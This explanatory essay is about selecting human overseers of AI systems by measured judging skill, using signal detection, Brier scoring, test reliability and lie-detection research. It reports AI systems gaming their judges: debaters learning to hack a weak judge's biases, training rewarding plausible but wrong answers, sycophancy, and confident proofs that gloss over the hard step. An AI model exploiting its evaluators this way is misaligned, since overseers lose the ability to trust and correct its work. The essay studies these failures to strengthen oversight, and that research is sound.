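# Choosing human overseers of AI by measured judging skill rather than credentials

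## Why does it matter who judges an AI's work?

AI developers rely on people to judge whether an AI system's work is good. People rate chatbots' answers, decide which of two arguing systems is right, and check what AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) have done. Anyone who decides whether a claim, an argument or an AI output is correct or honest is acting as a judge, and a judge who supervises an AI system is usually called an overseer. An organisation can hire judges on their credentials, meaning degrees, licences, job titles or years in a field. It can also test how well people judge and keep those who do it well.

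An episode from early 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge an AI's work. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, released ten problems that its members had solved without publishing the solutions, and let anyone try AI systems on them. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own trials, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran an internal model on the same problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first believed its attempt at the second problem was likely correct. After First Proof released its commentary and other mathematicians examined the same proof, OpenAI concluded that it was wrong.

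*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on First Proof's next round, in June 2026, in which some thirty specialists refereed proofs from four AI systems. Between them, the systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. But one submission, on an equation driven by random noise, was presented as a complete proof and was not one. At the decisive step it cited a known result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only "almost everywhere". That weaker condition allows exceptions, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The editors also saw a similar pattern in many submissions, which gave meticulous detail on the routine steps but appealed to "standard arguments" at the hard part.

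Subject knowledge clearly helped here, but it is less clear how to pick the most critical readers from among people who all have it. The problems' authors suggested mathematicians with expertise in the field, and the referees debated whether to reject one other submission or ask for major revisions.

### Where people's verdicts enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using human judgments of its answers. An annotator, someone who rates, ranks or corrects AI outputs for pay, reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict many such choices, then repeatedly adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Annotators see only a small share of those answers. The reward model scores the rest by imitating the annotators' judgment, including its faults.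 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes RLHF as common in current training, alongside a variant in which an AI supplies the feedback, partly because human labels are expensive.

Debate gives the judge more information. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. One side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the Alaska side has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passport services beforehand. Supporters of debate hope that when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws, the most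 convincing argument will also be true.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the standard set-up, experimenters tell the AI which answer to defend, and that answer is correct in half of the cases (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). The judge can ask questions in some versions, but nobody argues the other side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF because one AI system makes its case and a person approves or disapproves.

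People also miss errors when they check an AI agent's work on everyday tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that browses the web. One participant had the agent order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. In later rounds, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable". When the researchers redesigned the display, people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With twelve people in each study, these are rough indications, but they suggest that better tools will not always make up for a judge who misses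 errors.

The stakes are higher when the agent does research. In most fields, later experiments or a system's behavior in use will reveal a mistake that a reader missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on AI alignment, which aims at AI systems that do what people intend, has no such safe way to learn from its mistakes. It also warns that some future solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

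### Training rewards whatever wins the verdict

A judge's mistake matters more during training than in a review of finished work, because the AI learns from it. Irving and Askell warn that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people call best. It can come to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see, without any intention to deceive.

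What a model learns can depend on who judges it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model cannot find the right answer to a hard question. It gets a reward of 0.2 for admitting that it does not know, 1 for an answer the judge accepts, and 0 for an answer the judge rejects. If the judge accepts polished wrong answers with probability *f*, such an answer gets an average reward of *f*, so training favours it whenever *f* is above 0.2. A judge who accepts one wrong answer in ten therefore teaches the model to admit ignorance, while a judge who accepts half of them teaches it to make something up. The value of *f* also changes during training, which strengthens the features of wrong answers that the judge accepted and weakens those of wrong answers that the judge rejected, so the judge faces better-disguised errors over time.

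Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. They cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, is a related but milder problem. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, gives sycophancy as an example of the fragile alignment that training on preference ratings produces in practice.

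Annotators' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many annotators the developer hires, and the reward model learns them. A judge's overall error rate is therefore only part of what matters. Two people who are each wrong a tenth of the time are not equally good judges if one errs at random and the other trusts every confident citation.

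Irving and Askell expected debate to magnify these differences between judges. A strong judge can follow arguments that he or she could never have thought of, and so reaches better answers. A weak judge with a strong bias rewards debaters for feeding that bias. They guessed that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. They called this only an intuition, and allowed that the region in between might be wide or that the threshold might vary from question to question. Choosing the right judges could decide whether debate works at all if the threshold is sharp, while better judges would bring a more gradual gain if the region in between is wide.

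### Judging what is true and saying what one likes

Annotators may be asked to report a preference or to judge whether something is true, and the two tasks can look alike on the screen. An annotator who says which of two poems is nicer is reporting a preference, and there is no correct answer to check it against. But an annotator who says whether a sentence is accurate can be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a pure case of judging truth, in which participants read an AI-written sentence and rated its factual accuracy on a scale.

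Much of the human judgment used to train AI models mixes facts and values. Irving and Askell note that both affect which output people call "better". Their examples of better statements run from "rain falls from clouds" to "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". An annotator who picks the more flattering of two answers may sincerely prefer it, but the reward model may still learn that the flattering answer was correct. One of the main questions Voudouris and colleagues raise is how to interpret such ratings, because decades of psychology research show that irrelevant alternatives change people's choices and that numerical estimates drift towards the first number people see.

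Judging skill can be measured only on questions that have right and wrong answers. Dropping annotators who miss factual errors improves the data, but dropping those with unusual tastes changes whose values the model learns without making the data more accurate. Filtering by a single score can easily remove both groups, which is one reason Irving and Askell wanted careful scrutiny of any method for filtering judges.

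### From superforecasters to superjudges

In a 2019 paper addressed to social scientists, Irving and Askell of OpenAI proposed studying the human side of debate first, with people playing the debaters, because AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language. They drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They suggested that researchers might be able to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way, and have high confidence that debates judged by them would bring out the truth.

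That hope depends on several things that nobody knew. First, there has to be a way to tell good judges from bad ones. Irving and Askell proposed comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of known experts, but acknowledged that a good way to filter judges might not exist. They wanted a filter that would work without an independent source of truth, though testing it requires questions with known answers. Judging skill also has to carry across fields, because being good at only the kind of question used in the test gives little assurance that a judge can evaluate new arguments from a far more capable system. It would also help if people could learn the skill through practice, peer review or formal training in argument.

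A 2019 paper cautioned in a footnote that the people who know a subject best may not be the best at judging debates. It cited evidence that expertise seems to reduce bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Elsewhere, the paper argued that knowledge and judging ability are separate, and conjectured that the ability to weigh an argument might transfer between fields even where knowledge does not.

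Their own trials were a handful of informal games among colleagues. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued in front of a layperson, and one of them lied. The layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a later debate on a different question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it got it right. Games like these prove little, but they are a useful caution to anyone who scores judges that a wrong verdict can come from the format as well as from the person.

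The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, later took up these questions in its own research. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its alignment agenda, credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration for a list of problems about human error in training. In the situation it describes, the AI knows more about the task than the people rating it, other AI systems may help the raters, and each output has a quality that someone could in principle establish, even if nobody can see it at the time. The institute also wants trials in which people audit AI agents for sabotage. The auditors may not know the code, and their attention flags because nearly everything they review is harmless.

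Most of the example problems about raters concern how to help or combine them, by pooling their answers, letting them discuss, or giving them more time or an AI assistant. Only one proposes using a measurement to treat some raters as better than others. It would give less weight to "less calibrated individuals", people whose stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The search for superjudges that Irving and Askell imagined is a small part of the agenda.

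UK AISI's alignment team has also pursued a different approach. In a discussion of its May 2025 agenda, the team described starting from the assumption that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The team aims for debate rules that detect when these errors could change the final result and, in those cases, report uncertainty. Better judges would still help, since a smaller ε leaves fewer results that errors could change.

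Funding followed the agenda through the institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 and made its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists cognitive science among the funded fields. The fund has since closed to applications, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

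### What might identify a good judge

The question now also matters legally, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, still lists "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the fundamental questions that need an answer.

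Several kinds of evidence could help show who judges well. A credential shows that someone has studied or worked in a field, but it doesn't measure how well they judge. Reasoning tests measure more general skills, such as resisting a tempting wrong answer or noticing that a conclusion does not follow. A calibration test compares how sure people say they are with how often they are right. A task-specific test gives candidates samples of the actual work, such as twenty AI answers, seven of which the examiner knows contain an error, and counts what they catch and what they wrongly flag. A track record is a person's scored past verdicts on real questions whose answers later became known.

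## How is judging skill measured, and how much can selection gain?

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are sound. A judge who approves all of them without reading any is right 95% of the time. A second judge reads them all, catches 40 of the 50 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 40 sound ones. With ten misses and 40 wrong flags, the second judge is also right 95% of the time. An organisation that hired on percentage correct would rate the two judges equally.

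Judging skill can be measured with two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged. The judge who approves everything scores zero on both, while the careful reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. An examiner needs both numbers, because someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, notes that researchers still make the mistake of testing people on only one kind of item, so a habit of answering "yes" can pass for skill.

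### Sensitivity and the leaning towards one verdict

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the 1950s, uses the two rates to measure judges' skill and how readily they flag outputs. It assumes that every output gives the judge some impression of wrongness. Flawed outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some sound outputs look worse than some flawed ones. The judge flags any output whose impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A judge can improve one rate without worsening the other only by getting better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

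Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from flawed outputs and the average impression from sound ones, in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d′* of zero means the judge cannot tell flawed from sound. The usual measure of leaning is *c*, the negative of the average of the same two *z* values. It is zero for a judge with no leaning, positive for one who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

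Take a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, and two invented judges who both get 160 of the 200 right.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 62% | 2% | 80% | 2.36 | 0.87 |

Ben is better than Ada at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but he wants strong evidence before he flags anything. If he relaxed his criterion to the neutral point, he would get about 88% right. Ada is already at the neutral point and could improve only by getting better at telling the two kinds of output apart. Wixted gives the opposite case, in which two people have the same *d′* of 2.0 but score 84% and 74% on a memory test because the lower scorer says "yes" too often.

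The difference between sensitivity and criterion matters for hiring because instructions can move a criterion fairly easily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. They also describe radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays, partly because some needed more evidence than others before reporting disease. The remedy was to read every image with a lenient criterion and then re-read the positive ones with a strict one. Factory quality inspectors often catch fewer faults as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion drifts, so remedies for failing sensitivity don't help. People who audit AI agents for sabotage may well face the same problem.

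Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to the people who oversee AI. The clearest recent demonstration of its value used AI models as the overseers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, against customer reviews. In one version of the task, the reviews did not show which restaurant they described. Adding a detailed account of supposed checks to the recommendation lowered accuracy in that version from 80% to 70%, because the models rejected 60% of the sound recommendations, up from 39%. They still caught almost every error, and *d′* did not fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it), so accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested a loss of skill. The *d′* figures are imprecise because the hit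 rates were so close to 100%, but the criterion clearly shifted toward rejection.

Whether more suspicion is a fault depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues estimate that the detailed account made checking worse unless a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. An employer can decide that ratio and instruct judges accordingly, but cannot raise their *d′* by instruction.

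The area under the curve measures sensitivity from graded ratings. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item looks worse to the judge than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience how far they agreed with an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had shifted some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings separated 26 of these planted errors from 80 sound scores with an area of 0.77. If the experts' impressions of flawed and sound scores follow normal curves of equal width, that corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0, well below Ada's. This figure is for the group and doesn't show how much the twelve differed from one another.

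The criterion does not affect the score when a judge sees a flawed and a sound answer side by side and has to pick one. Wixted considers percentage correct a perfectly good measure for such choices. Stanislaw and Todorov add the condition that the judge must not favour one position, so an examiner should vary which answer comes first. A debate judge who picks between two sides does much the same task. Side-by-side choices are easier than judgments of single outputs. Ada would pick correctly in about 88% of such pairs, compared with her 80% on single outputs, so an organisation should not compare percentages from the two formats.

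Lopsided tests can also distort *d′*. The value of *z* is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, so examiners commonly replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of items. For the judge who approved all 1,000 outputs without looking, this gives a hit rate of 1% (0.5 out of 50), a false-alarm rate of 0.05% (0.5 out of 950) and a *d′* of 0.95. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set *d′* to zero when both rates are zero. Using equal numbers of flawed and sound items prevents the distortion.

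### Scoring stated confidence

A judge who says "90% sure" gives more information than one who says only "true". The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all answers, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

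Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, the examiner groups a judge's answers by stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between the confidence stated in each group and the share of claims in that group that were true, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It is large when the judge's confidence sorts likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, and it depends only on the questions. (Weather forecasters call the calibration part "reliability", which is unrelated to the reliability of a test.)

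Suppose that 50 of 100 claims are true. Cara gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. Dev gives 50 of the claims a 90% chance, and 40 of those are true. Dev gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and ten of those are true.

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Dev is overconfident but useful, and an employer who has noticed the pattern can read his 90% as 80% and his 10% as 20%, which improves his score to 0.16. According to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calibration error in general equals the improvement from such a correction, and resolution equals the corrected judge's advantage over someone who always states the overall share. No such correction would help Cara, who is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing, so resolution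 is the harder quality to supply after hiring, as sensitivity is for yes-or-no verdicts.

Because of the uncertainty part, Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. If 95% of outputs are sound, a judge who says "95%" every time scores 0.0475, far better than Dev, despite having no resolution. When people choose their own questions, as forecasters often do, researchers sometimes use item response models, which adjust for each question's difficulty. Splitting the score into its parts also requires many answers at each confidence level. Siegert warns that the estimates become unreliable when there are nearly as many levels as answers, so a short test should offer only a few levels.

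### Skill and luck in a test score

All these scores mix skill with luck. Classical test theory handles this with a simple model:

observed score = true skill + error

True skill here means the average score a person would get over an endless series of equivalent tests. A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, illustrates this idea with students who flip a coin before reporting their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from the same student comes close to the real age.

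Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true skill. If everyone had the same skill, all the variation would be luck and reliability would be zero. *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability* (Lewis, 2018) shows that reliability also equals the correlation between two equivalent tests, so examiners can estimate it without knowing anyone's true skill. They can correlate people's scores on two versions of a test, or on two halves of one test and then adjust for the halves' shorter length.

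Longer tests are more reliable because luck averages out. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), provided that the added questions are equivalent. On a short test, luck can change a score substantially. In the earlier example of twenty AI answers, seven of which contain errors, someone who catches five of the seven and wrongly flags two of the thirteen sound answers has a *d′* of about 1.6. One more lucky catch raises it to 2.1.

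Validity is how strongly test scores correlate with later performance on the job. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a test contained only flawed outputs, the same people who habitually flag outputs would score highest every time, because leaning towards one verdict is also a stable trait.

A test's reliability also depends on who takes it. Lewis cautions against applying a reliability figure from one population to another with a different spread of scores. A test that ranks a mixed crowd of online workers well may hardly distinguish between specialists of nearly equal skill.

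### What choosing the top scorers gains

The same model gives the expected benefit of hiring the top scorers. The best estimate of someone's true skill lies between their score and the group average. Lewis gives the formula, which goes back to the statistician Truman Kelley:

estimated true skill = average + reliability × (score − average)

Among the people hired, the average score lies above the group average by the selection intensity times the spread (standard deviation) of observed scores. Selection intensity depends only on how choosy the employer is. For the top 5% of a normal curve it is about 2.06, and for the top 20% it is 1.40. By Kelley's formula, the true gain is the reliability times that distance. The spread of observed scores equals the spread of true skill divided by the square root of reliability, so the formula simplifies to:

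gain in true skill = selection intensity × spread of true skill × √reliability

Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the test has equal numbers of flawed and sound items, so percentage correct is a reasonable score. On 20 questions, luck alone has a standard deviation of about 10 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 20). True skill contributes a variance of 64 and luck 105, so reliability is 64/169, or 0.38. Hiring the top 5% of scorers would raise average true accuracy by 2.06 × 8 × √0.38, or about 10 points. The people hired would average about 97% on the test and about 80% in true accuracy.

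Compare this with candidates who average 54% and differ by only 1 point. People's ability to detect lies may be close to this case.

| Candidates' true accuracy | Questions | Reliability | Test score of top 5% | True accuracy of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, spread 8 points | 20 | 0.38 | 97% | 80% |
| 70%, spread 8 points | 100 | 0.75 | 89% | 84% |
| 54%, spread 1 point | 20 | 0.008 | 77% | 54.2% |
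| 54%, spread 1 point | 100 | 0.04 | 64% | 54.4% |

The people who scored 77% in the third row are only about 0.2 points better than everyone else, although their score would look like exceptional talent. Even a perfect test could gain no more than 2 points from that group. Selection works only if people differ in skill and the test is long enough to detect the difference. Reliability reaches one half at about 33 questions when the spread is 8 points, and at about 2,500 when it is 1 point.

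These figures assume that scores follow a normal curve, which is only approximate near the top of a 20-question test because nobody can score above 100%. With that limit included in the calculation, the first group's top scorers get about 93% on the test and have a true accuracy of about 79%, so the normal curve overstates their scores more than their skill.

The formula can also compare ways of dividing a fixed number of test answers among candidates. An employer who wants to hire ten people could collect 20,000 answers by giving 200 candidates 100 questions each. The top 5% would be about 84% accurate. The employer could instead give 1,000 candidates 20 questions each and hire the top 1%, who would be about 83% accurate. The accuracy is about the same, but the longer test needs far fewer applicants.

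These estimates assume that the job requires the same skill as the test. If it doesn't, the gain is proportional to the correlation between the two skills. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread of skill on the job, the 10-point gain from the 20-question test falls to 5 points.

### Regression to the mean and hidden predictors

If the judges who scored 97% took a second 20-question test, they would average about 80%, even with no loss of skill. They were picked partly for good luck on the first test, and on average they would not be as lucky on the second. This effect, called regression to the mean, misleads anyone who retests only the highest or lowest scorers. A training course for the worst scorers will seem to work even if it teaches nothing, because their low scores were partly bad luck. A fair trial therefore needs a comparison group that gets no training.

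In the group averaging 70%, a candidate who gets 19 of 20 right has an estimated true accuracy of about 79%, with a standard error of 6 points. The candidate could plausibly be an ordinary judge or an excellent one, and the way to find out is to ask more questions.

Luck can also hide a test that works. Charles Spearman pointed out in 1904 that errors of measurement weaken the correlation between any two things. In modern terms:

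observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose a researcher gives 50 judges the 20-question test and later scores each on ten real verdicts. Skill on the test and skill on the job both average 70% with a spread of 8 points, and the true correlation between them is 0.5. Ten verdicts have a reliability of only 0.23, so the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.15. Even if the true correlation were zero, a study of this size would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about three times in ten. The researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that the test does not predict performance.

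Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, if both reliabilities are known. Psychologists disagree about how freely to make this correction. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* cites Schmidt and Hunter, who would correct every measure, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who would rather model the errors directly. For hiring, it makes sense to correct for noise in the outcome, because the employer cares about a judge's real performance, not luck on ten verdicts. Correcting for noise in the test would overstate its usefulness, because the employer has to choose people by their actual scores. Collecting more verdicts is better than either correction. With 100 verdicts per judge instead of ten, the expected correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.27.

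## Are some people reliably better at catching lies?

Since at least 1941, psychologists have tested how well people catch liars. These experiments suit the study of judging skill because the experimenter knows who lied and can score every judgment. In a typical experiment, about forty people, usually students, watch video clips of 16 strangers who each speak for just under a minute. Half of the statements are lies. The viewers cannot question the speakers and have no facts to check the statements against.

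Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments on detecting lies, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to believe what one is told.

A neutral criterion would have removed the truth bias but raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because liars and truth-tellers made nearly the same impression. The average *d′* was 0.24, compared with 1.68 for Ada, the invented judge in the earlier example. If an overseer with these judges' average hit and false-alarm rates reviewed 1,000 AI outputs, ten of them deceptive, the overseer would flag about five of the deceptive outputs and nearly 390 honest ones.

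Accuracy varied only slightly with the conditions of the test. People did worst with silent video, at 50.5%, and reached 53% to 54% when they could hear the speaker. They did about as well from a written transcript as from a full recording. Bond and DePaulo attribute this pattern to people's stereotype of a liar as tormented and fidgety. The stereotype is mostly visual, and it misleads people because many liars feel no torment and many honest people look nervous. Liars who had time to prepare were slightly harder to catch. Judges did a little better with speakers they had already seen (56% against 52%).

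Professional experience made almost no difference. The people trying to spot lies included 2,842 whose jobs are supposed to make them good at it. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) quotes the meta-analysis's accuracy figures as 54.5% for people such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices.

### Do judges differ at all?

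An average near 50% could still include a few gifted people among many who guess. Bond and DePaulo looked for them in a second meta-analysis (2008) of 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, describe its method and repeat it on two new groups. The first group was 123 students in Australia who judged recordings of people speaking German, a language they did not understand. The researchers thought differences in skill might be clearer if the judges could not follow the words. The second group was 117 people in Germany who judged similar recordings in their own language.

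If lie detection is a skill, someone who judges some speakers well should also tend to judge others well. Coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability, measures this kind of consistency within a single test. Researchers usually want a value of about 0.70, but Bond and DePaulo's estimate for judges' accuracy was 0.13.

The same verdicts can measure three other traits. A judge's credulity is the share of speakers the judge believes. A speaker's detectability is the share of judges who correctly decide whether the speaker is lying, and a speaker's credibility is the share who believe the speaker, rightly or wrongly.

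| Reliability (alpha) of | Bond and DePaulo | Law and colleagues, students without German | Law and colleagues, German speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Judges' credulity | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Speakers' detectability | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Speakers' credibility | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

(A negative alpha means that the answers showed no consistency at all.)

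In the last column's comparison, each speaker's score rests on 117 judges, while each judge's score rests on only 18 recordings. The formula for test length can correct for this difference. With only 18 judges per speaker, the reliability of detectability would still be about 0.83.

Bond and DePaulo also compared the spread of these scores after allowing for luck. Judges differed less in accuracy than in how readily they believed speakers, and speakers differed more than judges did. Bond and DePaulo estimated the true standard deviation of judges' accuracy at less than one percentage point. The alpha of 0.13 would imply a larger spread, of nearly five points on a test of 16 clips. Even with that spread, by the selection-gain formula, hiring the top 5% of scorers on such a test would raise accuracy by only three or four points.

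Their remaining test correlated judges' accuracy on truths with their accuracy on lies. Skill should raise both, while credulity raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies. The correlation was −0.09, and Law and colleagues found 0.18 in the students and −0.14 in the German speakers. These results are weaker evidence than the alphas, because the effects of a little skill and a little credulity could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero.

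These results suggest that accuracy depends mostly on who is lying. In the German sample, 90% of judges were right about the most transparent speaker and only 18% about the most misleading one. Some people look honest or shifty whatever they say, so judges do well with speakers whose manner happens to match their honesty and badly with the rest. Law and colleagues suggest that the high scores in some other studies came from speakers who were easy to read. They also gave the students tests of intelligence, emotion recognition, hearing and personality, and no score predicted accuracy after a correction for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence against those tests, because when the lie-detection score has a reliability of only 0.15, a true correlation of 0.5 with an otherwise good test would show up as less than 0.2.

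People also cannot tell how good they are at catching lies. In a 1997 analysis of 18 samples, DePaulo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Judges were more confident when they believed a speaker, whether or not the speaker was honest. Professionals are often more confident than laypeople without being more accurate, so an employer would learn almost nothing by asking applicants whether they are good at spotting lies.

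### The dispute over "wizards"

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan argued that a few people can reliably catch lies. In their best-known test, ten nurses said they were watching a pleasant nature film and described it, but half were actually watching gruesome medical footage. According to Science News' *Deception Detection*, about 500 Secret Service agents, federal polygraph examiners, judges and others tried to tell which nurses were lying. The Secret Service agents scored above chance. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank later reported in *A Few Can Catch a Liar* that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people were lying about their opinions.

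Ekman and O'Sullivan then searched for individuals who were outstanding at catching lies, whom they called wizards. O'Sullivan (2013), in *Is Le Mot Juste?*, defines a wizard as someone who scored 80% or more on at least two of three video tests, which covered lies about opinions, a theft and feelings. By then the project had found 50 wizards.

Bond and Uysal objected in 2007 that chance could have produced the wizards, and a simple calculation shows this is plausible. If each test has ten clips and everyone has a 54% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 9% of people would score at least eight on any one test, and about 2% would do so on at least two of the three. The project had screened about 12,000 professionals, though only a small number took all three tests. In one version of Bond and Uysal's calculation, chance alone would produce the 29 wizards known at the time if just 114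 people had taken all three. The project had also invited some people to the later tests based on scores they reported themselves.

O'Sullivan replied that the project had examined thousands of college students and found no wizards among them. Students should get lucky as often as police officers. If several thousand students had each taken all three tests, the calculation above would predict dozens of wizards. The reply is therefore a good argument if most of the students did take all three.

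O'Sullivan also reported that all the wizards did well on opinions, but their other scores differed by profession. The 18 police officers averaged 88% on the theft test and 69% on the feelings test, while the ten therapists and psychologists averaged 61% on theft and 82% on feelings. Picking people for their high scores guarantees high averages, but it doesn't explain why police should do better on theft and therapists on feelings. Luck also seems an unlikely explanation, although the groups are very small. If the pattern is real, it suggests that catching lies involves several narrow skills, each of which comes from familiarity with a kind of lie.

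The dispute became personal. In *Scoring and reporting*, Ekman's side accused Bond of using "a tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript to allege incompetence and suppression of data.

The best way to settle such a dispute is to test the high scorers again on new material. The psychologist Aldert Vrij tested people repeatedly and told Science News that the early results showed nobody who was consistently good or bad: "Nobody is 80 percent overall." But an experiment using statements from paroled felons found two correctional officers who scored over 80% in a first round and 90% in a second. Two people out of a larger pool do not show that wizards are common, but luck is a much less likely explanation for their repeated high scores than for a single one.

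Suppose one person in a thousand can judge lies with 80% accuracy, and everyone else is right 54% of the time. About three-quarters of the skilled judges would meet the project's standard, as would about 2% of everyone else. Because skilled judges are so rare, they would make up only about one in thirty of those who qualified. Among those who then met the same standard on three new tests, about half would be skilled judges. An employer could find such people by testing in several rounds, but would need many applicants and a large supply of new recordings.

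Critics of the null result also say that most experiments use trivial lies, which give liars no reason to feel anything that might show. O'Sullivan adds that most of the judges were students with little experience or motivation. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that people do detect lies when missing one would be dangerous, when calling someone a liar has few social consequences, or when researchers measure unconscious reactions instead of asking for a verdict. Results with more serious lies are mixed. In the 2006 meta-analysis, experiments that varied speakers' motivation found motivated liars slightly easier to catch, but a comparison across all the studies found no such difference. *The truth about lies* (2010) describes a test by Vrij and Mann in which police officers watched real public pleas for help, some made by people who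 were lying, and did no better than chance at spotting the liars.

### What changes when judges can ask questions

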